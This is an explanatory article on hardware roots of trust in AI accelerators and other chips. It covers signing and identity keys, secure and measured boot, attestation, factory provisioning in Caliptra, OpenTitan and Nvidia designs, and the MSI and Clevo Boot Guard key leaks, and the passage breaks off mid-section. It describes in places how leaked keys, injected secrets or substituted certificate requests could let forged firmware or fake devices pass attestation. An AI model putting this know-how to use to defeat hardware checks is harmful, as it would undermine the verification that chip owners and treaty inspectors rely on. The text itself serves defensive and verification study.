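# Signing-key leaks and provisioning failures in hardware roots of trust

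## What a hardware root of trust is and which keys it depends on

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that every later security check relies on and that nothing else checks. It usually consists of a small processor, a short program that nobody can change after manufacture, and a few permanent or secret values. Phones, games consoles and servers contain one, as do the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run most large AI models. The root of trust controls which firmware the chip will run. Firmware, according to NIST, the US standards agency, is software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. The root of trust also lets the chip prove to somebody far away what it is and what it is running.

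Nothing checks the root, so someone has to vouch for it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's framework for such proofs, uses the term "roots of trust" for the components that need vouching for because the device produces no evidence about them. The manufacturer normally vouches for them, using cryptographic keys.

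### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed size. Suppose a manufacturer, Example Chips, ships a firmware file that consists of the numbers 12, 7 and 20. A toy hash function could add the numbers and keep the remainder after division by 33. The sum is 39, so the hash is 6. If someone changes the 20 to 22, the hash becomes 8. With this toy function, it is easy to find different files with the same hash, since the same numbers in another order also give 6. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one, so the hash can stand in for the file.

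A key pair is a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, Example Chips has the private key 7 and the public key 3, and both work together with the number 33. To sign the firmware, the company raises the hash to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

6⁷ mod 33 = 30

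It ships the file with the signature 30. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the third power:

30³ mod 33 = 6

That matches the hash of the file. The altered file hashes to 8, but the signature still gives 6, so the check fails. A forger needs the private key to make a signature that gives 8. With a number as small as 33, anyone can work out the private key from the factors 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and the scheme's security depends on how hard those numbers are to factor. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so a chip can do it without storing a secret.

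The check shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the file, but identifying that holder requires a certificate. A certificate authority (CA) signs a statement that the public key (3, 33) belongs to Example Chips, and anyone who already trusts the CA's public key can rely on the statement. The CA's key may need a certificate too, so certificates form chains, and each chain ends in a root certificate that its owner signed with its own key. No signature can prove that the root certificate is genuine, so the person checking must already have it from a reliable source. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the security of Nvidia's H100 GPU from experiments, patents and driver code. They found that the checking software discards the root certificate it receives from the GPU's driver and uses its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver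 could supply an entirely false chain.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot applies the signature check at every stage of start-up. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a simple example, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore. A first bootloader, which Graphcore wrote into one-time-programmable memory at the factory, runs at power-on. It loads a second bootloader from ordinary flash memory, checks its signature with Graphcore's firmware-signing key, and runs it only if the signature is valid.

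The H100 has a longer chain. Where the board carries an external security chip, start-up begins there, and both that chip and permanent code inside the GPU check the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. Gu and colleagues traced the next handover in detail:

1. The driver on the host computer places a firmware image in ordinary memory and sends the security processor its address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
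2. The security processor copies the image and verifies the signature.
3. The image starts to run, then loads and validates the larger program that manages the GPU.

Without the copy, the host could swap the image after the check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's own white paper, states that the hardware blocks any change to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset.

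Secure boot happens inside the chip, so a remote party learns nothing from it. It also accepts bad firmware that carries a valid signature. This includes old versions with known vulnerabilities, unless the maker has built in a way to revoke them. NVIDIA added firmware revocation in the two generations before Hopper, the H100's generation, and added measured boot only with Hopper.

In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device in which a program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating-system kernel. The record is useful only if the bootloader cannot edit the entry about itself, so the read-only program has to sign that entry or store it where the bootloader cannot change it. Measured boot does not block any code from running, so a chip with measured boot but no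 secure boot would run hostile firmware and accurately record its hash.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a remote party read that record and check it. The remote party challenges the chip with a random number called a nonce. The chip returns its recorded hashes and the nonce under one signature. The remote party checks the signature, follows the certificates back to a root it trusts, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with the reference values that approved firmware should produce.

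The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old but valid response, but it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older than the signature. This is normal for firmware hashes, because the chip takes them as it starts up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If an intruder exploits a bug to take over a running program an hour later, the hashes stay the same.

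An H100 report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component or configuration. The checking software reads the GPU's reported driver and firmware versions, downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for those versions, and compares the records with them. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the key that signs the report from a secret held in its fuses and certain firmware measurements, so if that firmware is different at startup, the key is different too.

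A successful attestation confirms that a device is one Nvidia vouches for and that Nvidia approved its firmware. It provides no evidence about Nvidia itself, because Nvidia made the chip, certified its key, and runs the services that supply the reference values and report whether a certificate is still valid. Nvidia also offers a service that does the whole comparison for the customer. Nvidia's white paper overstates what attestation shows by presenting it as the step that confirms that hardware vendors "did the right thing". Attestation is still enough for a bank renting GPUs from a cloud company, because the bank is worried about the cloud company.

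### The two kinds of key

Secure boot depends on a firmware-signing key, and attestation depends on a device identity key. The two keys are kept in different places, and losing one causes different damage from losing the other.

The manufacturer keeps the private half of a firmware-signing key, so taking the chip apart yields nothing that could sign firmware. The chip needs only the public half to check signatures. To save space, a common design stores just a hash of the public key on the chip, since a SHA-256 hash takes up 256 bits of permanent memory and an RSA key needs 2,048 or more. The public key then arrives with the firmware. The chip hashes it, compares the result with the stored hash, and, if they match, uses the key to check the firmware's signature.

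The danger is that a private firmware-signing key will leak from the company that holds it. One key often covers a whole product line, and anyone with a copy can produce firmware that every chip in the line accepts, which is why the 2023 leak of keys from the computer maker MSI mattered so much. The chips running the unauthorized firmware are real, so their identity keys still work and their certificates are still genuine.

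Measured boot partly defends against this. If permanent code hashes the false firmware before starting it, the attestation report will contain a value that isn't on any reference list. But some firmware helps produce the report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that malicious firmware in that position might conceal itself, and that inspectors may have to strip chips down layer by layer and scan the memory that stores the earliest code. They expect attestation to catch at least the less sophisticated cases. The reference lists are also signed, so the manufacturer has another private key to protect.

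The private half of a device identity key is in the chip, and a certificate authority (CA) certifies the public half. Nvidia burns the H100's private key into the silicon during manufacture, and only one of the GPU's internal processors can read it. On the Graphcore chip, the second bootloader derives identity keys from secrets in the device, and Graphcore would issue the certificates for them.

An attacker who obtains a device identity key can impersonate the device without using a chip. Software on an ordinary computer could answer the challenge with the hashes the remote party expects and pass every check, because only the key ties the answer to a piece of hardware. Measured boot doesn't prevent this, since the software can report those hashes without booting the code they describe. If each chip has its own key, a leak compromises one identity, and revoking that key's certificate stops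 the impersonation once someone notices. If many chips share the key, the leak affects all of them.

Trust in the identity keys depends on the CA's private key, and whoever controls it can certify any number of devices that never existed. An attacker may not need to steal that key to get their own key certified. Birkholz and colleagues note that public keys need no secrecy on their way to the CA but do need a secure chain of custody, because an attacker who inserts their own public key gets a genuine certificate for it.

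### Why fuses are hard to alter and hard to repair

The hash of the firmware-signing key must be stored where an attacker cannot change it. If it were in ordinary flash memory, an intruder could replace it with the hash of their own key and sign any firmware they liked. Chip makers therefore use fuses, which are bits of on-chip memory that can change only once, for example from 0 to 1, and never back. Fuses often also hold the secret from which the device identity key is derived, and the lifecycle state, which records whether the chip is in test, in production or retired. Once the factory has set and locked the fuses, no software can rewrite them, whatever its privileges.

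The manufacturer cannot change the fused hash either, so if the matching private key leaks, the chip will go on accepting signatures from that key. Designers can reserve spare fuses for a replacement key, but only before the chip is made. The start-up code is also permanent, and Baker and colleagues cite flaws in Apple's that no electronic update could fix. To illustrate the cost of replacing chips, they price 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion in total. They quote an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

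Some security settings are stored in rewritable memory instead of fuses. One such setting turns on the H100's confidential mode, in which the GPU shields its memory from the host computer. Changes to it take effect at the next reset, so a cloud company can turn the mode on for one customer and off for the next. A setting that an outside party relied on would need to be permanent, or at least impossible to change unnoticed.

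### Prover and Verifier

In the treaty setting, the Prover is the party whose chips are checked and the Verifier is the party or body that checks them, terms Baker and colleagues take from computer security. The Prover owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings, and may have access to a state's laboratories, whereas Nvidia's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from those its protections are meant to withstand. A rival state may also control the chips' design and manufacture. It would then control the firmware-signing key, the CA and the reference values, and could order the manufacturer to produce false firmware or false devices without needing a leak. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) examines how hardware could be proved genuine without a trusted manufacturer, and notes that even a hard-to-copy key derived from a chip's physical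 irregularities does not show that the rest of the circuit matches its published design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier might take over the authority to approve firmware, and that the two sides might produce the reference values together. They also think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for this purpose.

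## How keys and settings are written into a chip at the factory

Provisioning means writing keys, certificates and security settings into a device during manufacture. A new chip has blank fuses, so it has no identity and cannot check whether firmware came from its maker. Over several stages of testing, factory machines give the chip a secret, certify the matching public key, and then disable their own access to the chip.

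Nvidia publishes little about how it writes keys and settings into its GPUs, but two open designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, have much fuller documentation. Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs and other AI accelerators. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, maintains it. OpenTitan is a design for a security chip, and Caliptra's circuit for tracking lifecycle states comes from it.

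Suppose Example Chips designs an AI accelerator with Caliptra inside. A foundry makes the wafers, silicon discs that each hold many copies of the chip, and a separate test house packages and tests the chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends, but does not require, a sequence for writing keys and settings into the chip. It does not cover the security of the factory's computers and networks. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the foundry nor the test house can be relied on to keep device secrets.

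### Wafer test and packaging

Every chip starts in a lifecycle state called Raw, with all its fuses at zero. An automated machine called a tester connects to the chip's test port, where it can reach only the lifecycle controller. This circuit records the chip's state and enforces that state's limits. The tester sends a password-like token, and the controller moves the chip into a state called TestUnlocked. Blank fuses cannot hold a token, so this first one is built into the circuitry and is the same in every chip. It may keep a thief from unlocking a stolen wafer, but it cannot keep out the foundry, which built the circuitry containing the token.

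In the TestUnlocked state, the tester can control the processors and examine the circuits directly. It checks that the chip works, then writes the tokens, most of them 16 bytes long, that will authorise later changes of state. In OpenTitan's flow it also writes an identification number. The tokens reach each chip unencrypted, so anyone who controls the tester can copy them, although software on the chip cannot read them later. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the chip's designer may use the same test tokens for every chip, in which case a single copied token would unlock every chip.

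The factory must close the test port before writing the identity secret, because an open port could expose it. OpenTitan's hardware blocks the storage of root secrets while a chip is in a test state.

Before sending the chips to the test house, the tester can put them into TestLocked, a state as restrictive as Raw. A thief who had the tokens could still reopen a chip on the way. The thief would find no identity secret to steal, but could burn fuses before the test house did. The test house cuts up the wafer, packages the chips, unlocks them and tests them again, since packaging can damage them. It writes no secrets at this stage. In OpenTitan's flow, it records each chip's identification number with the test results, so Example Chips can compare that list with the chips that ship.

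### Final test and the permanent settings

The tester next uses a token to move the working chips into the Manuf (manufacturing) state, where they receive most of their permanent settings. The table lists Caliptra's main states and the access each allows.

| State | Access for outside equipment | What goes into the fuses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Lifecycle controller only | Nothing |
| TestUnlocked | Full test and debug access | Tokens for later changes of state |
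| TestLocked | Lifecycle controller only | Nothing |
| Manuf | Lifecycle controller, and optionally a chip-level port | Identity secret, hashes of firmware and debug keys, certificate details |
| Prod | Lifecycle controller, unless a signed request reopens debugging | Owner's random values, revocation bits, minimum firmware versions |
| RMA (return for repair) | Full test and debug access | Nothing |
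| Scrap | Lifecycle controller only | Nothing new; the chip erases its secrets |

One of the settings is the hash of the firmware-signing key. Caliptra has room for sixteen such hashes of 48 bytes each, including spares for replacement keys. The hashes can be public but must be correct. A tester with the wrong file could burn in the hash of a test key, and manufacturers have shipped devices with test keys or unfinished fuses.

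The tester also writes the hashes of up to eight public keys for debugging. Anyone who holds a matching private key can reopen debug access after the chip has shipped, so Example Chips has to guard those private keys as well as its firmware-signing key. Another fuse, a single bit, turns off the check that rejects outdated firmware. If the tester sets it by mistake, the chip will permanently accept old, vulnerable versions.

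CHIPS Alliance's guide is inconsistent about how much debug access the chip allows in the Manuf state. According to its text, debug access opens again, but its table allows much less and reserves access to the processors for a separate, specially unlocked state. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers from Google and Microsoft, has the same table. The chip receives its identity secret in Manuf, so a debug port into the security processor could put that secret at risk.

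### Three ways to give a chip its secret

The identity secret can come from a machine in the factory, from a random number generator on the chip, or from tiny physical differences between chips.

OpenTitan documents the first method, injection, in detail. A server on the factory floor is connected to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses keys without releasing them. The chip creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the server through the tester, with a tag showing that the message came from a real chip. The server generates the chip's secrets and encrypts them so that only the temporary private key can decrypt them. The tester passes the encrypted secrets to the chip, which decrypts and stores them.

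The test house's staff see only encrypted data, but the server has handled every secret in unencrypted form. If it kept copies, anyone who obtained them could impersonate every chip it had served, and inspecting the chips would not reveal the copying. NXP's *User Guide* for trust provisioning describes a smaller arrangement in which a smart card acts as the HSM, so customers can use factories they do not trust, though they still have to trust the card.

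Injection also makes it possible to give several chips the same secret. CHIPS Alliance's design specification, *Caliptra*, tells vendors to consider whether their injection equipment could do this, even across different classes of device.

If the chip generates its own secret, no factory machine needs a copy of it. In Caliptra, the tester sets a request bit and restarts the chip. The permanent start-up code confirms that the chip is in the Manuf state, reads 512 bits from the chip's random number generator and sends them to the fuse controller. The factory then burns the fuses. It learns the public key that the chip later derives from the secret, but not the secret itself.

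The weakness of generating secrets on the chip is that a faulty generator may produce predictable or repeated ones, and the factory cannot read them to check. It can compare public keys to find exact repeats, but this will not detect secrets that an attacker could guess. Caliptra also allows the chip to combine its own random number with a value from the factory. If the combination is sound, an attacker has to know both inputs.

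Both methods leave a secret in fuses, where it remains when the power is off. A laboratory that opened the chip might be able to read it. Caliptra therefore stores the secret in encrypted form and decrypts it in hardware at start-up. However, all chips in a class share the same decryption key, which is part of the design, so anyone who learned it could decrypt the fuse contents of any of them.

The third method derives the secret from small manufacturing differences in the chip instead of storing it. When a memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1, and these differences make most cells settle at the same value each time. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physical unclonable function (PUF). A few cells settle at different values from one start-up to the next, so the chip needs error correction to reproduce the same secret.

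Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the chip must later recover the key bit 1. It repeats that bit five times to get 11111, then compares the two strings position by position, recording a 1 wherever they differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip can keep in ordinary memory. At the next start-up, one cell has flipped and the pattern is 10010. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of the digits are 1, so it recovers the key bit 1.

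Someone who reads the helper data learns only that the original pattern was either 10110 or 01001. The first corresponds to a key bit of 1 and the second to 0, so if both patterns are equally likely, the helper data does not reveal the key bit. The factory learns the helper data and the public key, but if a test mode lets the tester read the raw pattern, anyone who copies that pattern effectively has the secret.

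### Deriving keys from the secret and the firmware

An industry standard called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, describes how to derive keys that depend on both a fused secret and the firmware, as the H100's attestation key does. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the fused secret the unique device secret, or UDS. The chip combines it with a hash of the first firmware it loads, and the result is the compound device identifier, or CDI. Bech (2022), in *DICE*, gives the formula that many designs use:

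CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

Here H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key with a message. Nobody can compute its output without the key, and the output does not reveal the key. The CDI is secret, despite its name. The chip uses it as the seed for a key pair. The same seed always gives the same pair, so the chip can recreate its keys at every start-up instead of storing them.

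The previous section's toy hash gave 6 for Example Chips' firmware and 8 for an altered version. As a toy replacement for HMAC, multiply the UDS by the hash and keep the remainder after division by 101:

| | Original firmware (hash 6) | Altered firmware (hash 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A (UDS 23) | 37 | 83 |
| Chip B (UDS 45) | 68 | 57 |

Changing the firmware changes each chip's CDI and the key pair derived from it. A remote party that knows chip A's public key for the original firmware will reject a signature from the altered version. The two chips have different CDIs even when they run identical firmware. In this toy version, someone who knew the CDI 37 and the hash 6 could work out the UDS, but using HMAC instead prevents that.

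Firmware that can be changed must not have access to the Unique Device Secret (UDS). According to Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, the hardware uses the UDS once at start-up, passes the Compound Device Identifier (CDI) to the firmware it has just measured, and then blocks access to the UDS.

If the factory certified a key that depended on the firmware, every firmware update would require a new factory certificate. Caliptra avoids this by deriving four keys in sequence. The factory identity key depends on the UDS alone. The owner identity key also depends on random values that the chip's buyer can burn into reserved fuses. The third key also depends on a hash of the first changeable firmware and the chip's security state, including whether debugging is on. The fourth also depends on a hash of the firmware that runs in normal operation. Each key signs the next key's certificate.

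| Event | Factory identity key | Owner identity key | First-firmware key | Runtime key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware changes | Same | Same | Same | New |
| First firmware changes | Same | Same | New | New |
| Debugging is turned on | Same | Same | New | New |
| Owner burns new random values | Same | New | New | New |

This structure lets an update repair some leaks. Suppose a bug exposes the secret behind the runtime key, and Example Chips releases corrected runtime firmware. The new firmware has a different hash, so the chip derives a new key. The attacker cannot compute the new key without the first firmware's secret, but can still sign as the old version, so the remote party has to stop accepting that version.

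If the bug exposed the first firmware's secret instead, updating the runtime firmware would not help, because the attacker could hash the new firmware and derive the new key. Example Chips would have to change the first firmware. If the UDS leaked, no firmware update would help, because the attacker could repeat the whole calculation. The factory identity key cannot be renewed, and in Caliptra its certificate expires in the year 9999.

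The owner's random values offer some protection if the UDS leaked before delivery, because an attacker with the UDS alone cannot derive the new owner identity key. But as CHIPS Alliance points out, the owner has to register that key securely when the chip arrives, because the attacker could use the stolen UDS to register a false one. The feature protects whoever burns the values, which in the treaty setting would normally be the Prover, so the Verifier would gain nothing unless it supervised the process.

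### Certifying the identity key

The new chip still needs a certificate for its factory identity key. The tester asks the chip for a certificate signing request, a message that contains the public key and the details that should appear in the certificate. The chip adds an HMAC to the request, using a key it shares with the factory's HSM. The tester forwards the request, and the HSM checks the HMAC and signs the certificate with the factory CA's private key.

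Caliptra does this twice, once for an elliptic-curve key and once for ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The manufacturer keeps the CA's signatures, which take up 96 and 4,627 bytes, in ordinary storage. This does no harm, because a remote party will notice if someone alters them. The chip keeps 96 bytes of certificate details in its fuses and rebuilds the certificate at start-up.

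The HMAC addresses the chain-of-custody problem that Birkholz and colleagues raised. Caliptra 1.0 did not protect the request against that kind of substitution. Later versions do, as long as the key behind the HMAC stays secret. Anyone who has that key can present a public key generated on a laptop as if it came from a new chip. On-chip generation does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to learn any real chip's secret.

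OpenTitan uses a similar tag, but does not publish the details of how the chip and server agree on the key. Its designers assume that the foundry and the test house will not collude to attack this step. This assumption is reasonable for a company that buys from two independent suppliers, but much weaker if one government can give orders to both.

The company that makes the chip does not have to be the one that certifies it. Trippel and colleagues describe three arrangements:

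- A company that builds chips for its own use collects the requests and certifies the keys itself, either at once or later.
- A vendor that builds chips for one customer sends the requests to that customer securely. The chips arrive without a certificate, and the customer certifies them on receipt.
- A vendor that sells on the open market certifies the chips before they leave the factory.

The second arrangement is the most interesting for a treaty because it shows that an outside body could issue the certificates. That body would still depend on the vendor to send requests only from real chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, is drafting a standard way for a device to request and receive an identity certificate. This would make it easier to add a second issuer, but the draft does not cover revocation.

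At the end of OpenTitan's provisioning flow, the server sends each certificate to an online registry, which also publishes the list of revoked certificates. Buyers can check the chips they receive against the registry, but this check will not detect a counterfeit whose certificate came from the factory's certificate authority (CA), because that certificate looks like all the others. The CA's key therefore needs the most protection, and careful operators generate such keys in front of witnesses.

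### Locking the chip

Caliptra's fuse memory is divided into partitions, each with space for a digest, which is a short value computed from the partition's contents. Once the tester writes the digest, the partition locks and nobody can change it, except to erase secrets at the end of the chip's life.

The factory has to write and lock data in the right order. In OpenTitan, part of the material for the identity key is stored in flash memory, and locking the secret fuses also blocks access to that area. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns that the factory has to write the flash before it locks the fuses. A mistake in this order becomes obvious when the chip fails to produce the right key, but a partition that the tester forgot to lock may cause no visible fault.

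The tester then moves the chip from Manuf to Prod, the production state. Caliptra records the state in fuses as a 48-byte counter that can only go up, so a production chip cannot return to a test state. An OpenTitan chip shuts down all its functions if its fuses hold any combination that does not match a valid state. This should prevent an attacker from unlocking the chip by damaging a few fuses.

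Some fuses remain writable after shipment. The owner of a Caliptra chip can burn in random values, revoke a firmware-signing key or raise the minimum firmware version. The guide calls for these changes in the field, so chips that left the factory with identical settings may later differ.

Caliptra allows debugging after shipment if the request carries a valid signature, while OpenTitan does not allow it in the production state because someone with debug access could take over a chip without its processor detecting it. Caliptra addresses that danger with the key derivation described above. A chip with debugging turned on derives different keys, and its certificate records the change. This protects a remote party that reads the certificate, as long as the debug session cannot interfere with the code that writes it.

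OpenTitan lets a faulty chip go back to its maker with full debug access, in a lifecycle state called RMA. To enter this state, the maker needs a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases the owner's data. The chip's keys depend partly on its lifecycle state, so the maker cannot use RMA to impersonate the chip as it was in service. A cautious buyer can ask for chips in PROD_END, a version of the production state from which RMA is impossible.

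### What Nvidia documents

Nvidia's fullest public account of a factory certificate chain concerns the switch trays that connect the GPUs in its server racks, not the GPUs themselves. Each tray contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys. NVIDIA (2026) describes a root certificate authority (CA), an intermediate CA at the company's headquarters, and several intermediate CAs at each manufacturing facility that certify the devices.

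Gu and colleagues extracted the certificates from a working H100 system and found that they form a chain with five levels. The table compares the two chains.

| Role | Switch-tray TPM | H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's identity root CA | Nvidia's root CA |
| Intermediate | TPM identity CA, at headquarters | Model CA |
| Issuer of device certificates | Facility CAs, several at each site | Provisioner CA, location not given |
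| Key in the device | Attestation key in the TPM | Device identity key in fuses |
| Key that depends on firmware | None listed | Attestation key |

The chains have a similar shape, and the name "provisioner" suggests that the H100's third level also operates at the factory. Gu and colleagues do not report where the provisioner CA's private key is kept or how many such keys exist.

The location of a signing key affects how much damage its theft would do. A thief with a key from one facility's CA could certify false devices until Nvidia revoked that CA. Revocation would also invalidate every genuine device it had certified, so having several CAs at each site reduces the number of devices affected. If one provisioner key covered every H100, revoking it would disable attestation for all of them.

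NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the upper certificates for the VR NVL switch tray. The third level has four certificates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. An outsider can use the list to see which of the four is in a particular tray's certificate chain, but the names do not identify a factory.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a DICE certificate chain for BlueField-3, a network processor. The firmware image contains the first three certificates, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The chip creates the last two each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware, and the other a hash of the runtime firmware. BlueField-3 has additional slots for a customer's own certificates, but the external security chips that Nvidia uses elsewhere accept only certificates from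 Nvidia, which would make it harder to add a treaty body as a second issuer.

Some of the H100's factory settings can be checked through its attestation report. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a slide deck by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), lists the security fuses, including those that control debugging and firmware revocation, among the items that the GPU measures for the report. If a GPU left the factory with debugging enabled, the measurement should differ from Nvidia's reference value. This check has the same limits as the rest of the report.

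The slides also show fuses for the identity key, with the public half in rewritable memory on the board. But neither the slides nor Nvidia's white paper explains how the private half got into the fuses. The chip may have generated it, or a factory server may have injected it. For the GB200 switch system, Nvidia states that only the attesting component has its private key. That could be true if the chip generated the key, or if a server injected it and then deleted its own copy.

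Nvidia's public accounts of the H100 leave out which company operates the equipment that writes the key, how the CA confirms that a request comes from a real GPU, and when in the process the fuses lock. Nvidia's device certificate website has a section on certificate policies, which usually describe how a CA checks requests and protects its keys. A Verifier would need those details most for the provisioner CA.

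## How the MSI and Clevo leaks undid Intel Boot Guard

Intel Boot Guard, a secure-boot system for PCs with Intel processors, checks the start of the UEFI firmware, the software that runs before the operating system loads. The check depends on a key hash that the computer's manufacturer burns into fuses. In 2023 a ransomware gang that had broken into the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI published private keys that match the hashes in more than a hundred of its products. In 2025 another manufacturer, Clevo, was found to have included its own private keys in a publicly downloadable firmware update. Outsiders can now use the leaked keys to sign firmware that the affected machines will accept, even though Boot Guard's cryptography did not fail in either case.

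### The chain of checks

Intel has published little about Boot Guard's inner workings, so most public descriptions come from people who took firmware apart. One of the fullest is Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), from a company that specialises in firmware security. When the PC powers on, the checks run in this order:

1. The processor's microcode, which is Intel's lowest-level code, finds a start-up module in the PC's flash memory. It copies the module into the processor's own cache and checks Intel's signature.
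2. The start-up module reads a small file called the key manifest and hashes the public key inside it. If the result matches the hash in the chipset's fuses, the module uses that key to check the manifest's signature.
3. The key manifest contains the hash of another public key. The module uses it in the same way to check a second file, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains the hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the manufacturer's firmware. The module hashes the block and compares the two values.
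5. The initial boot block runs and checks the rest of the firmware.

Boot Guard itself checks only the initial boot block because checking the whole firmware image would take too long, according to the reference chapter *Intel® Boot Guard*. The manufacturer decides how that block checks the rest of the firmware. The table shows who controls each part.

| Part | Who supplies it | What the PC checks it against |
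|---|---|---|
| Start-up module | Intel | Hash of Intel's key, in the processor |
| Key manifest | Computer maker | Hash of the maker's key, in the chipset's fuses |
| Boot policy manifest | Computer maker | Key hash in the key manifest |
| Initial boot block | Computer maker | Hash in the boot policy manifest |
| Rest of the firmware | Computer maker | Hash or key in the initial boot block |

The computer maker burns its key hash into fuses at the end of production. According to *Bootguard*, a set of independent technical notes, while the new machine is in a manufacturing mode, a management processor copies the hash and a few policy settings from flash memory into the fuses. The processor then burns one more fuse to end the mode, after which the PC ignores the copies in flash.

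One policy setting turns on verified boot, which blocks firmware that fails the checks, and another turns on measured boot. The ThinkPads in the notes had verified boot on and measured boot off.

Intel gave the manufacturer two keys so that it could recover from the loss of one. For example, a laptop maker might use one key-manifest key for a whole series and a separate boot-policy key for each model. If one model's boot-policy key leaks, the maker can generate a new one, put its hash in a new key manifest, and send both to customers in a firmware update. The old manifest still has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to put it back. *Bootguard* lists a defence against this, which is to compare the version number in each key manifest with one stored in the fuses.

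None of this helps if the key-manifest key leaks, because the attacker can then sign a manifest with any version number and any boot-policy key, and the maker cannot change the fused hash.

The arrangement also depends on the two keys being different. Binarly examined Lenovo's published firmware and found that models in the ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktop lines used the same key for both manifests. On those machines, one leak would break the manufacturer's entire part of the chain.

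### The theft at MSI

According to the technology news site BleepingComputer, a gang called Money Message attacked MSI in March 2023, claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data, and demanded $4 million. In April, MSI confirmed in a filing with the Taiwan Stock Exchange that it had been attacked, as Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* recounts. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. The gang received no money and began publishing the files in early May.

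The files included private signing keys and source code for MSI's firmware. Kaspersky's *MSI leak* argues that a company of MSI's size should keep such keys in an HSM, or at least on computers isolated from the rest of its network. If the keys had been in an HSM, the thieves could have copied every file on MSI's servers without getting a key. Kaspersky also notes that MSI's public statements about the breach did not mention the keys.

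Binarly searched the archive and found two main groups of keys. Its later review of several leaks, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), counts 27 firmware-image keys, which cover 57 MSI products, and four Boot Guard keys.

The MSI archive contained both firmware-image keys, which sign the updates that customers install, and Boot Guard keys. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told BleepingComputer that an attacker could use a firmware-image key to deliver malicious firmware through MSI's normal update tools. On a PC with Boot Guard turned on, a changed boot block would fail the check at the next start-up unless the attacker also had the Boot Guard keys for that product.

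MSI can revoke the image keys but not the Boot Guard keys, so Kaspersky expects the image keys to matter less over time, although this may take months or years.

Press reports disagree about how many products the Boot Guard keys cover. BleepingComputer, Computing and Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) give 116. iTnews' *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked* and Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023) give 166. Both numbers come from Binarly. iTnews cites Matrosov's Twitter post of 4 May 2023, and Tom's Hardware cites a list Binarly posted on GitHub. But BleepingComputer linked to Binarly's list the same week and counted 116 devices on it.

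Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) repeated the higher figure that July, but Matrosov and Pagani gave 116 in 2025 without commenting on the change. The numbers differ in only one digit, so one may be a typo, though Binarly could also have edited the list. The lower figure is safer to use because it is Binarly's most recent and fits BleepingComputer's description of the list.

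Either figure is a number of product models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many individual computers are involved.

### Keys on other companies' products

On 5 May 2023 Matrosov wrote that an "Intel OEM private key" had leaked and that the leak affected the whole industry. The OEM (original equipment manufacturer) here is the company that builds the computer, but readers could easily think Intel had lost a master key. Intel replied three days later that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys in question and that "these are not Intel signing keys", according to the statement in ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023).

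That fits Boot Guard's design, in which the key manifest belongs to the computer maker. But Binarly found that a leak at one company affected another company's products, which should not happen if each maker generates its own keys.

The clearest example is an earlier leak, in the autumn of 2022, when someone put 6 gigabytes of firmware material for Intel's Alder Lake processors on GitHub. It contained Intel's reference code, additions by the firmware company Insyde, Lenovo's own version, and Boot Guard private keys. Matrosov and Pagani say it is still unclear whether the uploader made a mistake or meant harm.

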